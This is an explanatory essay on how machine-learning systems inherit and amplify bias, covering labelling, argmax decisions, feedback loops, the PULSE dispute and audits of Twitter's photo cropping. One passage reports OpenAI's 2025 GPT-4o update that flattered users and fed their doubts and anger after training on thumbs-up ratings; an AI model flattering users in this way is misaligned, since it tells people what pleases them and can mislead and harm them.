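Companies that want software to detect abusive posts usually pay people to label examples. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect, or by self-identified African Americans, as offensive compared with other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias with all five.

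A difference in rates doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since one collection of tweets might contain more insults than another. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment on annotators, who were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English. The words were the same, so the label depended partly on what the annotator knew about the dialect. The experiment doesn't establish which label was correct, and there may not be a single correct answer for offensiveness.

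Chatbots also learn from people's opinions of their answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. This was one of several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, so nobody has shown that the ratings alone were at fault. The harm was not specific to any group. OpenAI's tests, which relied partly on the same kind of ratings, did not stop the release. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

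### When the old labels are the best available

Developers can reasonably say that they use these labels because they have no better ones. Insurers hold detailed cost records, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the care programme was partly meant to save money.

But a better measure can be useful even if it covers only a sample of people. The IRS learns how much tax people failed to report only when it audits them, and its ordinary audits concentrate on people it already suspects. Its random audits avoid this problem. Fewer than 72,000 of them were enough to compare the targets, although Americans file about 148 million returns a year. A hospital could similarly examine a random sample of patients to check whether cost understates illness more in one group than another.

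Predicting total underreported tax would add about $310 to the cost of the average audit, because the share of audits that go to low-income claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Those audits cost the IRS about $370 each, compared with $23 for other claimants. The average audit would also uncover about $4,200 more in underreported tax, before appeals and unpaid debts, so the extra expense looks worthwhile if the agency can find the staff.

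The objection is stronger in hiring and admissions, where people disagree about what merit is and can't check it afterwards. Isley and colleagues suggest keeping the old labels but restricting the inputs. They worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 criteria, such as grades and work experience, and used a language model to score each application on them. Models trained on these criterion scores fitted the corrupted labels less well than models trained on the full documents, but predicted the original, uncorrupted scores better. They also showed almost no bias in the matched-pair test.

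This works only if the prejudice depends on something outside the list of legitimate criteria. When the researchers corrupted the scores to favour applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the quality of the admitted class fell as the advantage grew. An applicant's subject was on the list, so the model learned to overvalue it.

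## How training and decision rules enlarge a skew in the data

In the admissions experiment, the model's predictions reproduced nearly all of the prejudice that the researchers had put into the scores. Sometimes a model's outputs are even more skewed than its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. One cause is that a system that has to give a single answer makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the most common one. Amplification is hard to measure, though, and one well-known kind becomes much smaller when researchers make sure that the things they compare are comparable.

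### Why accuracy rewards exaggeration

Suppose a model has to decide whether the person in a dim photo of a kitchen is a woman or a man. The photo doesn't settle it, but 60% of the training photos that look like this one carry the label "woman", and the model has learned that figure correctly. The system still has to turn 60% into an answer. It could sample, which means answering "woman" at random 60% of the time. Or it could follow the argmax rule, which always acts on the highest-scoring option, however small its lead. For 100 such photos, showing 60 women and 40 men, these are the expected results:

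| | "Woman" answers | Women called men | Men called women | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Argmax rule | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Sampling gets the proportions right but is wrong 48% of the time. The argmax rule is wrong only 40% of the time, but all of its errors are on men, and no men appear in the output.

No compromise between the two does better than argmax. If *p* is the true share of women and *q* is the share of "woman" answers, given without any further information about the photo, then

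error rate = *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *p* − *q*(2*p* − 1)

Whenever *p* is above one half, the error rate falls as *q* rises, so the most accurate policy is to answer "woman" every time. But the gain in accuracy can be tiny. When *p* is 51%, sampling is wrong 49.98% of the time and argmax 49%, so leaving out all the men improves accuracy by only about one percentage point.

A developer who compares the two systems on accuracy alone will choose the one that exaggerates the skew. Brighter photos would reduce the exaggeration, because the argmax rule, which picks the highest-scoring option, exaggerates only when a photo is ambiguous. More photos of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model's estimate was already right. Twitter's photo cropping also used the argmax rule.

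### Cooking, in the photos and in the predictions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification in models that describe photos. One model learned from the imSitu collection to name the activity in a picture and who was doing it. It scored the two together, so signs of cooking could raise the score for "woman". The researchers calculated women's share of the people doing each activity in the training labels and in the model's predictions for new photos, and took the difference as the amplification.

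Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training photos and 84% in the model's predictions. The paper's abstract describes this as a disparity growing from 33% to 68%. These often-repeated figures are the gaps between women and men in percentage points (67 against 33, then 84 against 16).

The argmax rule could produce a jump of this size. If half the cooking photos were clear enough for the model to get right, and it had only the 67% to rely on for the other half, it would label 67% of the first half women and all of the second half, or 83.5% overall. This shows only that the rule could have such a large effect, since nobody counted how many photos were unclear. But the model was weak by today's standards. It got both the activity and a given role right only about 24% of the time, which suggests that many photos were unclear to it.

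Cooking is also an extreme case. The average amplification was 5.0 percentage points for activities, and 3.6 points in a second test with everyday objects such as forks and snowboards. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The average was higher, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one sex made up at least 70% of the people. Some smaller skews also grew a lot, such as the one for serving, where women were about 60% of the people in the training photos and 88% in the predictions.

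The best evidence that the decision step matters is the researchers' fix, which left the trained models unchanged. It adjusted only how the system chose its answers, keeping the proportions for each activity or object near those in the training data. On the test photos, this cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, while accuracy hardly changed (from 24.14% to 24.01% in the activity test). Much of the amplification could therefore be removed without retraining the models or collecting new photos. The rest remained, perhaps because the models had linked it to details in the pictures.

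### When prompts and captions differ

An image generator starts from random noise, so it can produce a different picture each time. This is closer to sampling than to argmax, so one might expect the pictures to reproduce the proportions in the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar tested this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), using Stable Diffusion, which was trained on public pairs of web images and captions. They generated pictures for 62 occupations with four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation.

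At first, the model appeared to amplify the skew in its training data strongly. Its images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images. For example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones.

But people writing captions tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected, whereas the researchers' prompts contained no gender words. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women contained a gender word, compared with 30% for men. When Seshadri and colleagues looked only at engineer captions without gender words, women made up 10% of the training images, the same share as in the generated ones, so the model had reproduced the proportion found in images whose captions resembled the prompts.

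They then made the comparison progressively fairer:

| What they compared | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts with captions that had no gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts with the most similarly worded captions | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with similar captions that had no gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
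| The same, counting only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

The 0.68 slightly understates the amplification because it includes prompts that state the person's sex, such as those mentioning a "female mechanic", and the model drew the stated sex 98% of the time. The 2.05 is a better measure, and it is still only a sixth of the original figure. For prompts beginning "A portrait photo of", however, 8.72 points of amplification remained after both adjustments to the captions, and Seshadri and colleagues could not explain them.

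This finding doesn't help someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If the model mostly copies a pattern in how people write captions, rewriting the captions may do more good than changing the model. Researchers can trace outputs back to the training data like this only when the data are public. The training data are also public for OLMo, a language model in which researchers have looked for amplification.

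### The same model with different settings

A trained image generator still has settings that its user or developer must choose. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept the trained model fixed and varied these. One setting is the guidance scale, *w*. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction for the requested subject and one for no subject in particular, and the software combines them:

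combined prediction = prediction for the subject + *w* × (prediction for the subject − prediction for no subject)

Stronger guidance (a higher *w*) makes the picture more typical of its subject. The researchers trained small models on handwritten digits, most of which had a background colour matched to the digit. A single trained model could reduce this bias or amplify it, depending on the settings. The matching colour appeared less often than in the training data when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong.

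They also asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer and varied the number of noise-removing steps. The share of pictures that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so the exceptions fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality stopped improving well before the bias stopped growing, so a developer might be able to use fewer steps with little loss of quality. Roos and colleagues suspect that small numerical errors in short runs let rarer pictures through, but they did not prove it. They also did not establish how many lawyers in the training images were men, so the result shows that the settings change the skew but does not show that the model exaggerates the skew in its data.

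### When outputs become training data

So far, the model or decision rule has exaggerated a skew in a fixed dataset. In many real systems, decisions also determine what data get recorded next. For example, police find crime mainly where they patrol.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the police case with an urn of coloured balls. The balls stand for recorded crimes, with one colour for each of two areas, A and B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and a single officer patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added.

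Say a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. A fair split would send the officer to B on 52.4% of days. If *x* is B's current share of the balls, its share of the new balls is

0.11*x* ÷ (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*))

B's share of the new balls is always a little more than *x*. When B has 60% of the balls, it gets 62.3% of the new ones, and when it has 90%, it gets 90.8%. B's share keeps rising, and the researchers proved that in the long run it reaches 100%. A difference of one percentage point in the crime rates therefore leads to the officer never visiting A. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so the visits don't reliably end up evenly divided.

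This model chooses the officer's destination by sampling rather than by the argmax rule. Sampling preserves the proportions in the data for a single round of outputs, but a skew can still grow when a system learns from the results of its own outputs.

The researchers also ran the model with figures for two parts of Oakland, California, using past police records as the starting data and estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it. Discarding some of the crimes that patrols found did correct it. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes they find there, so that frequent visits don't count as evidence of frequent crime.

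These results come from simulations that make a generous assumption, that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere used, its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. The urn's steady climb to 100% is therefore a result about a simplified model, but it does explain why a system of this kind can't correct itself just by collecting more data.

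Language models can get into a similar loop because the web now contains a lot of text written by earlier models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that generated text over-represents majority patterns and that this skew compounds with each round of training. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with a small language model and 27,752 short, human-written professional biographies. They trained the model on the biographies, had it complete each one from its opening words, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds. About half of the text in each round was the model's own.

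To measure bias, the researchers had the model identify each person's profession from new biographies, then scored how much its accuracy differed between men and women in the same job. A score of zero would mean no difference.

| Round | Inequality score | Accuracy on professions | General-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human biographies only | 13.18 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
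| 2 | 15.37 | 79.7% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 80.5% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 81.9% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 77.4% | 32.1% |

The changes systematically increased the model's existing advantage in recognising female nurses and male professors. In the first round, the bias rose while the other two measures hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only those two would have missed the increase.

The researchers also stress that bias grew while perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. But they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so the drop may mean only that the text had become more predictable.

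Other results were less steady. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the inequality score rose to 18.82 in the second round and was back at 13.45 by the fifth, when accuracy on professions had dropped to 71.7%. The score on one separate test of gender stereotypes doubled over the five rounds of completed biographies, while the score on another ended slightly below where it started. Proskurina and colleagues used a single model with half a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems have, and did not filter its output as a careful developer might. The experiment shows that the loop can amplify bias, but it is weak evidence about how much this happens in the largest models.

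### PULSE and the argument over data

In June 2020, these questions led to a public dispute over PULSE, a tool released by Duke University researchers that turns a tiny, blurred photo of a face into a sharp one that would match the input if shrunk. Someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. According to VentureBeat, it also made Muhammad Ali white, gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and gave Asian women white features.

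Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, tweeted that the Obama picture showed the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." As Synced (2020) reported, he explained that the system had learned mainly from photos of white people, and predicted that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African.

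Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written Gender Shades, answered that she was "sick of this framing". The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020) reproduces much of the exchange that followed. "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," Gebru wrote, and urged LeCun to listen to scholars from marginalised communities who had been explaining this for years. Her tweets pointed to a tutorial but did not set out the technical case. She had made part of that case a year earlier in *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), which describes how hiring and policing systems create the biased records they later learn from.

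LeCun replied that the bias in this case clearly came from the data, but that he had never claimed systems are biased *only* when data is biased. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features (the aspects of the input that a model uses), the model's architecture, the objective it is trained to meet, and how people deploy it. This position is much closer to his critics' than his first tweet suggests.

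LeCun argued that engineers used to introduce their own biases when they designed features by hand. Modern networks learn features from raw pixels, which, he said, "leaves us with data as the primary source of bias". He thought that choosing one standard architecture over another would not favour particular kinds of people. His preferred remedy was to show the model each category equally often during training.

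Several researchers objected to the ranking. Maxim Raginsky called it a bold assertion that needed proof, since what a model learns depends on data, architecture, objective and training method together. Yoav Goldberg pointed out that systems often amplify a small bias in the data. Alex Rubinsteyn said that showing a model each category equally often is an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell worried that blaming data excuses designers from thinking about their own assumptions. Suresh and Guttag cite LeCun's tweet when they object to the phrase "data is biased".

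In one of the most specific replies, El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the choice of objective can change the face a system produces from the same data, though he was probably wrong about the details. He said that, trained on the whole American population, a system that minimised squared error would make almost everyone look white, while one that minimised absolute error might make more people look black. Suppose that 60% of the faces matching a blurred photo have a skin brightness of 0.8 and 40% have 0.3. The answer with the least squared error is the average, 0.6. The answer with the least absolute error is the median, 0.8, which is the majority's value. In this simple case the objective does change the face, but in the opposite direction to the one he described.

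The argument was also about manners and authority. Critics accused LeCun of lecturing an expert on her own subject and asking her to be less emotional. He answered that he had written for everyone reading, not just for her. Gebru left the conversation, and LeCun later announced that he was leaving Twitter.

LeCun was probably right that PULSE produced white faces because of its training data. The tool's creators also blamed racially imbalanced data, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. But this explanation is incomplete. A version trained in Senegal, LeCun's own example, would presumably turn white people African, and even a perfectly balanced collection would not enable the software to identify which of many matching faces was the real one. A designer could have shown several possible faces, or none. Someone could also have tried the tool on people of colour before releasing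 it. Deborah Raji, who had repeated the Gender Shades test with Buolamwini, called the failure to test it this way astounding negligence in a Verge report that the AI Incident Database carries.

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, argued that design choices, as well as the data, affect how much harm a model does. She also pointed out that to rebalance a dataset, developers must know in advance which groups will suffer and have labels for those groups and for everything that could stand in for them, but they often have neither. The design choices she discusses include how long training lasts and whether developers use techniques that protect the privacy of people in the data, both of which can affect accuracy for small groups.

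Engineers often shrink a model so that it will run on a phone, for instance by deleting most of its weights, the adjustable numbers set in training. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this on models trained to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training photos and blond men only 0.85%. Deleting 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the models wrongly labelled people blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

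That comparison makes the result look clearer than it is. The men's rate started very low and rose from about 0.9% to 1.4%, while the women's rose from about 4.1% to 4.4%. The rate of the opposite mistake, missing people who were blond, rose by 40.3% for women but only 8.4% for men, partly because the full-size models already missed 63% of blond men. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The gap by age is more convincing, because total errors rose by 35.8% for older people and 20.6% for younger ones.

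The full-size models were already bad at spotting blond men, who were very rare in the data, so LeCun's side has a fair point. But the extra errors for older people came from an engineering decision, since the photos and labels had not changed. The effect of that decision also depends on how engineers carry it out. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that, with suitable training, developers can delete up to about 90% of a model's weights without necessarily adding bias.

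## Twitter's photo cropping and the preference for white faces

Twitter's engineers made two of the design choices that can enlarge a skew when they built the system that cropped users' photos. They deleted some of the network's weights to make it faster, which is called pruning, and they had the system use the argmax rule. In September 2020, users noticed that its previews tended to show white faces and cut out Black ones. Larger tests later confirmed the preference, although its size depended heavily on the photos. People often blame the preference on training photos that were mostly of white people, but no published study seems to have tested that explanation, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well.

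### How users found the problem

Colin Madland, a white Canadian PhD student, tweeted a screenshot of himself beside a Black colleague to show that Zoom kept failing to detect the colleague's head during video calls. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, even after he swapped the two halves of the picture and tweeted it again. He posted the tweets on 18 September 2020, according to Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*.

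The next day, an engineer called Tony Arcieri posted pictures with the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other. They were about 600 pixels wide and 3,000 tall, with a large white gap in the middle (PetaPixel, *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias*, 2020), so a preview had room for only one of the men. It showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom. Somebody wondered whether McConnell's red tie was the reason, so the testers swapped the two men's ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) records that people then varied the background and the contrast, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

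Flipping the picture in these tests ruled out position as the cause, and swapping the ties ruled out the ties. Posting the same two portraits repeatedly added little evidence, because the model gives the same picture the same scores every time. The McConnell test showed that the system preferred one photo of a white man to one photo of a Black man.

Vinay Prabhu, a machine-learning researcher, tested Twitter's cropping on 92 pairs of Black and white faces from the Chicago Face Database, a collection of standardised portraits. The previews showed the Black face in 52 pairs and the white face in 40, as Gizmodo (2020) reported. If the system had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the result isn't evidence of a preference for Black faces, and it doesn't rule out a modest preference for white ones. Prabhu told VentureBeat (*Apparent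 racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*) that people were already using the figures as proof that the system was not racist, and he had second thoughts about running a bigger experiment.

Twitter said it had tested the model before releasing it and found no racial or gender bias. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company put two faces in one picture, in random order, and recorded which face got the higher score. It repeated this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. Twitter called its failure to publish the method earlier an oversight, but it still didn't publish the counts.

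A test with 200 trials has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Twitter's later study found that the model picked white faces over Black ones 54% of the time. If that was also the true rate in the first test, 200 trials would have produced a result clearly different from chance only about one time in five, so Twitter's engineers could have run an honest test and still missed the problem.

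Three students in Bern also read too much into a small test, but reached the opposite conclusion. In January 2021, Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner tested 30 pairs of computer-generated faces. Twitter showed the lighter face in 14 pairs and the darker face in 14, and the results for the other two were inconsistent. *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping* suggested that any earlier bias was gone. The students admitted that the experiment was small, and 30 pairs are too few to distinguish a repaired system from a moderately biased one.

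### How the system chose a crop

Until 2018, Twitter cropped photos by detecting faces. It then switched to predicting saliency, or how likely people are to look at a given part of an image. The training data came from experiments that recorded where people looked in pictures. Twitter's researchers named three public datasets of this kind. The engineers started with a large network called DeepGaze II, trained a smaller network to imitate it, and then pruned the smaller one.

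The finished network produced a grid of scores for each new photo, with one score for each part of the picture. The software found the highest score and placed the crop around that point. If the crop would have run over the edge of the photo, the software shifted it back inside. When the left and right halves of the grid were nearly the same, the software ignored the highest score and cropped to the middle.

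The McConnell and Obama picture was 583 pixels wide and 3,000 tall. A preview whose height is 0.56 times its width, a common shape, would be about 326 pixels tall and show 11% of the picture. The white gap between the two men was 1,226 pixels tall, so the crop could not include both. Most photos can be cropped without leaving anyone out, so the preference for white faces matters mainly when a picture contains several people who don't all fit in the preview.

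The process has no step that detects faces or race. Faces tend to score highly because people tend to look at them, but so do text, objects and areas of high contrast. Saliency is also a proxy label for the importance of each part of a photo.

A saliency model can miss what interests people most in an image. *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"*, hosted on Prabhu's website, gives the example of the 2020 US vice-presidential debate, when a fly settled on one candidate's head and became the main talking point. The model gave the fly little or no saliency and concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth. The critique adds that people look at different things after half a second than after five seconds, and that Twitter never said which moment its training data represented.

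### Twitter's own study

Twitter published a much larger test in May 2021. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), built a dataset called WikiCeleb. It combined photos of people who have Wikipedia pages with each person's gender and ethnic group from Wikidata, a related database. The groups large enough to use were 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men.

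For each pair of groups, they drew one photo at random from each, joined the two side by side, and ran the model on the result. The group whose photo contained the highest score won. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair of groups. With demographic parity, each group would win half the time. If the favoured group wins 50 + *d* per cent of the time, then

parity ratio = (50 − *d*) ÷ (50 + *d*)

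These are the results, including two broader comparisons from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) and some rounded figures from Wired's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021):

| Favoured group v other group | Favoured group wins | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White women v Black men | 63.5% | 0.57 |
| White women v white men | 62% | 0.61 |
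| All women v all men | 58% | 0.72 |
| White women v Black women | 57% | 0.75 |
| All white people v all Black people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White men v Black men | 52% | 0.92 |

The cropping algorithm also favored Black women over Black men, though by a smaller margin than it favored white women over white men. Twitter's post gave no figure for Black women compared with white men.

The preference for women was stronger than the preference for white people, although the public argument was mostly about race. The crop favored the white person in 54% of pairs and the Black person in 46%, an eight-point gap that Twitter's post describes as a 4% difference from parity. Each comparison used 10,000 pairs, drawn from fewer than 2,800 photos, not the 10,000 images mentioned in Wired's subheading.

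Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of about one percentage point, but they reused photos, and each white woman's photo appeared around 47 times in a set of 10,000 pairs. The margin describes only how precisely they measured the model's behaviour on these particular photos. A different set of photos could have moved a result by more than a point, so the 52–48 split between white and Black men is weak evidence about men in general.

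### An independent audit

Prabhu also ran a larger test with two colleagues, comparing Twitter's system with similar ones from Apple and Google. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, copied the layout of the McConnell and Obama picture exactly, with two faces of equal size and a white block between them. The faces came from the Chicago database, where lighting, clothing and expression vary little. They made 500 pictures for each pair of groups and counted which face survived the crop:

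| First face v second face | Twitter | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women v Black men | 448–52 | 111–389 | 99–299 |
| White women v Black women | 409–91 | 104–396 | 180–209 |
| White women v white men | 351–149 | 183–317 | 119–287 |
| White men v Black men | 294–206 | 137–363 | 128–265 |
| Black women v Black men | 269–231 | 339–161 | 120–294 |
| Black women v white men | 256–244 | 385–115 | 196–193 |

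Google's numbers don't add up to 500 because about a fifth of its crops landed on the white block and showed nobody.

The audit found that Twitter's system favoured the same groups Yee and colleagues had reported, but by far larger margins. The parity ratio for white women and Black men was 0.12, compared with 0.57 in the company's study. Given the same pictures, Apple's and Google's systems mostly kept the Black face. Google's would also have picked Obama in the original picture of him and McConnell. The highest point on Apple's grid for that picture was McConnell's red tie, which someone had wrongly suspected of causing Twitter's crop.

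Prabhu and colleagues warn against relying on these exact figures. They found that changing the lighting, the background or the ratio of height to width could transform the results, making it "worryingly easy to ethics-wash" them. Yee and colleagues had found no significant change when they scaled their photos to the same height, but they had kept each photo's proportions, which the audit had not done.

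*Beyond Skin Tone*, a later study, did keep the proportions. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) ran Twitter's model on 22,500 pairs drawn from 739 faces and rated each face as if it were a chess player. A face gained points when the crop kept it, and gained more for beating a highly rated rival. If two faces have ratings *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, the estimated chance that the first one wins is

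1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

Light skin had an average preference of 60.73%, or a lead of about 76 points. The study also found a 58.25% preference for redder skin over yellower skin. The algorithm favored light, reddish skin most and dark, yellowish skin least, a pattern that comparing only Black and white people would not reveal. The preference for lighter faces has appeared in three sets of tests with different photos or layouts, although no single number describes its size.

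### What might have caused the preference

In the most informative experiment in Twitter's study, Yee and colleagues made a small change to the method. They scored each photo separately and compared the highest scores, instead of joining two photos and scoring the result. The preference for women hardly changed, but the preference for white people shrank among women and reversed among men, in favor of Black men.

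A white man's photo scored higher than a Black man's only when the two were part of the same picture. If the network had simply learned to give white faces higher scores, the preference should have remained when the photos were separate. The racial gap among men must therefore have depended on the rest of the picture as well as the face.

Yee and colleagues suggest that contrast with the background may explain the preference for white faces, since most of the WikiCeleb photos had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. They cite Prabhu's 92 pairs as support, because those portraits had plain white backgrounds and the system slightly favoured Black faces. But that result is compatible with chance, and later experiments count against the idea. Prabhu and colleagues used portraits from the same database, with more white space between them, and Twitter's model strongly favoured white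 women. *Beyond Skin Tone* also used these portraits and again found a preference for light skin. Contrast would predict a preference for dark skin against white backgrounds, which would fit Apple's results better than Twitter's.

Contrast within the face is harder to rule out as an explanation. The model sometimes gave its highest score to an eye, and dark eyes stand out more against light skin, whatever the background. In a small side test, the model preferred Asian faces to Black ones 62% of the time and to white ones 60% of the time. Yee and colleagues thought this might be because the Asian people in the photos had skin about as light as white people's but darker eyes. They left the result out of the main findings because the test used few photos and had margins of error of four percentage points.

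The researchers give a related explanation for the preference for women. Women's photos had higher maximum saliency scores than men's, but their median scores were not similarly higher. This suggests that women's photos had more extreme peaks rather than higher saliency overall, perhaps because make-up increases the contrast in a face. Some of the peaks were on text or logos, though, and the researchers describe all their explanations as suggestive.

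The argmax rule probably widened the gap, because it always picks the highest-scoring point, however small its lead, and Yee and colleagues report that people in the same picture usually have very similar scores. In a group photo of AI researchers, moving from the best point to the second-best shifted the crop from the bottom half to the top. Argmax can't create a preference between groups by itself, since two groups with the same range of scores would each win half the time. Yee and colleagues did not rerun their 10,000 pairs with a different rule, so it is unclear how much of the gap argmax accounts for.

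Yee and colleagues state that they did not study whether the human gaze records used as training data contributed to the preference for white faces. Saying that the training data was "too white" could mean several things. The pictures might have contained few Black people, so the network had few examples to learn from. The viewers might have looked at white faces more often, in which case the network copied a real human habit. Or light faces might have stood out more in those pictures. Collecting more photos of Black people could help with a shortage of examples, but it would not change how viewers divide their attention.

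Twitter later wrote that biases in the model "are often learned from the training data", citing the results of a public competition to find the model's flaws. The entries it described had tested the finished model, and such tests can't show where a bias came from. Twitter added in a footnote that it did not mean to suggest bias was purely a data problem.

Apple also trained its model on records of where people looked, but in the audit that model favoured Black faces. Learning from human attention therefore doesn't always produce a preference for white faces. Twitter's data could still have caused its model's preference, because Apple may have used different pictures or different viewers.

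Outsiders could not fully examine the data. Prabhu and colleagues noticed that Twitter's 2018 announcement mentioned "some third-party saliency data" used for the smaller network, but the company's study listed only three public datasets. Pruning may also have contributed, since Hooker and colleagues had found that it can raise errors more for some groups than for others. A proper test would be to retrain the network on altered gaze records, or without pruning, and then repeat the comparisons. Recording where people look in pictures of two faces would also help show whether the model's choices matched theirs.

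### Crops of women's bodies

Users also complained that the system cropped photos to women's chests or legs. In January 2019, a technology news site tweeted a picture of two women and two men who worked in AI, and the preview cut off both women's heads but neither man's. Few people joined in then, and Shen and colleagues can't say for certain why the 2020 case spread so much further.

Yee and colleagues tested the complaint that the model had a "male gaze", meaning a tendency to present women as sexual objects. They used 100 photos of women and 100 of men, choosing tall pictures with more than one salient area. The crop missed the head in at most three photos of each sex, and in those the most salient point was on something like a shirt number or a badge. Ten more photos of each sex, chosen because they showed bare skin, gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the model probably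 did not have a male gaze.

Prabhu and colleagues picked 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, where sponsors' logos cover the background, and found the problem in 138 of them (41%). The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums. Apple's system cropped none of these photos that way, and Google's failed to include the whole face in only three.

The two results are compatible. Both teams thought the model tended to crop towards text and logos, and the audit deliberately used photos full of them. The 3% figure is the better guide to ordinary tall photos, and the 41% figure to the kind of picture that users had complained about. The explanation would be little comfort to the women in the pictures, because people who saw a crop of someone's chest couldn't tell that a logo had caused it.

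### The bias bounty

Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. In 2021, Twitter tried the same approach with bias. It shared the saliency model and the cropping code, and gave anyone who registered a week, from 30 July to 6 August, to find harms that its own study had missed (Twitter, 2021). Entrants had to demonstrate a problem and explain why it mattered, and a panel of four judges helped review the entries. Points depended on the kind of harm and were then multiplied according to factors such as how many people it might affect.

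The winning entry altered faces to make the model more likely to keep them. The changes made the faces slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. This method is stronger than comparing photos of different people, who differ in many ways. The runner-up found that the model rarely picked people with white hair, and also studied group photos that included people with disabilities. The third-place entry tested memes and found that the model favoured English text over Arabic script. Another entry found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. According to NBC's *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*, researchers also found that it tended to ignore people who wore headscarves or used wheelchairs.

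One entrant, Verő, looked at objects instead of people in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*. Verő used photos of homes around the world, labelled by family income, and paired those from the poorest quarter with those from the richest. The model tended to pick the poorer family's walls, floors and ceilings, but the richer family's shoes and washing detergent. Verő suggested that the model favoured clutter, shiny surfaces and logos. Poorer homes had more cluttered rooms, and richer ones had shinier products. A model with no information about wealth could therefore still show the poor mainly through their mess. Verő had time to test only 31 of more than 1,000 kinds of object and room, and called the findings preliminary.

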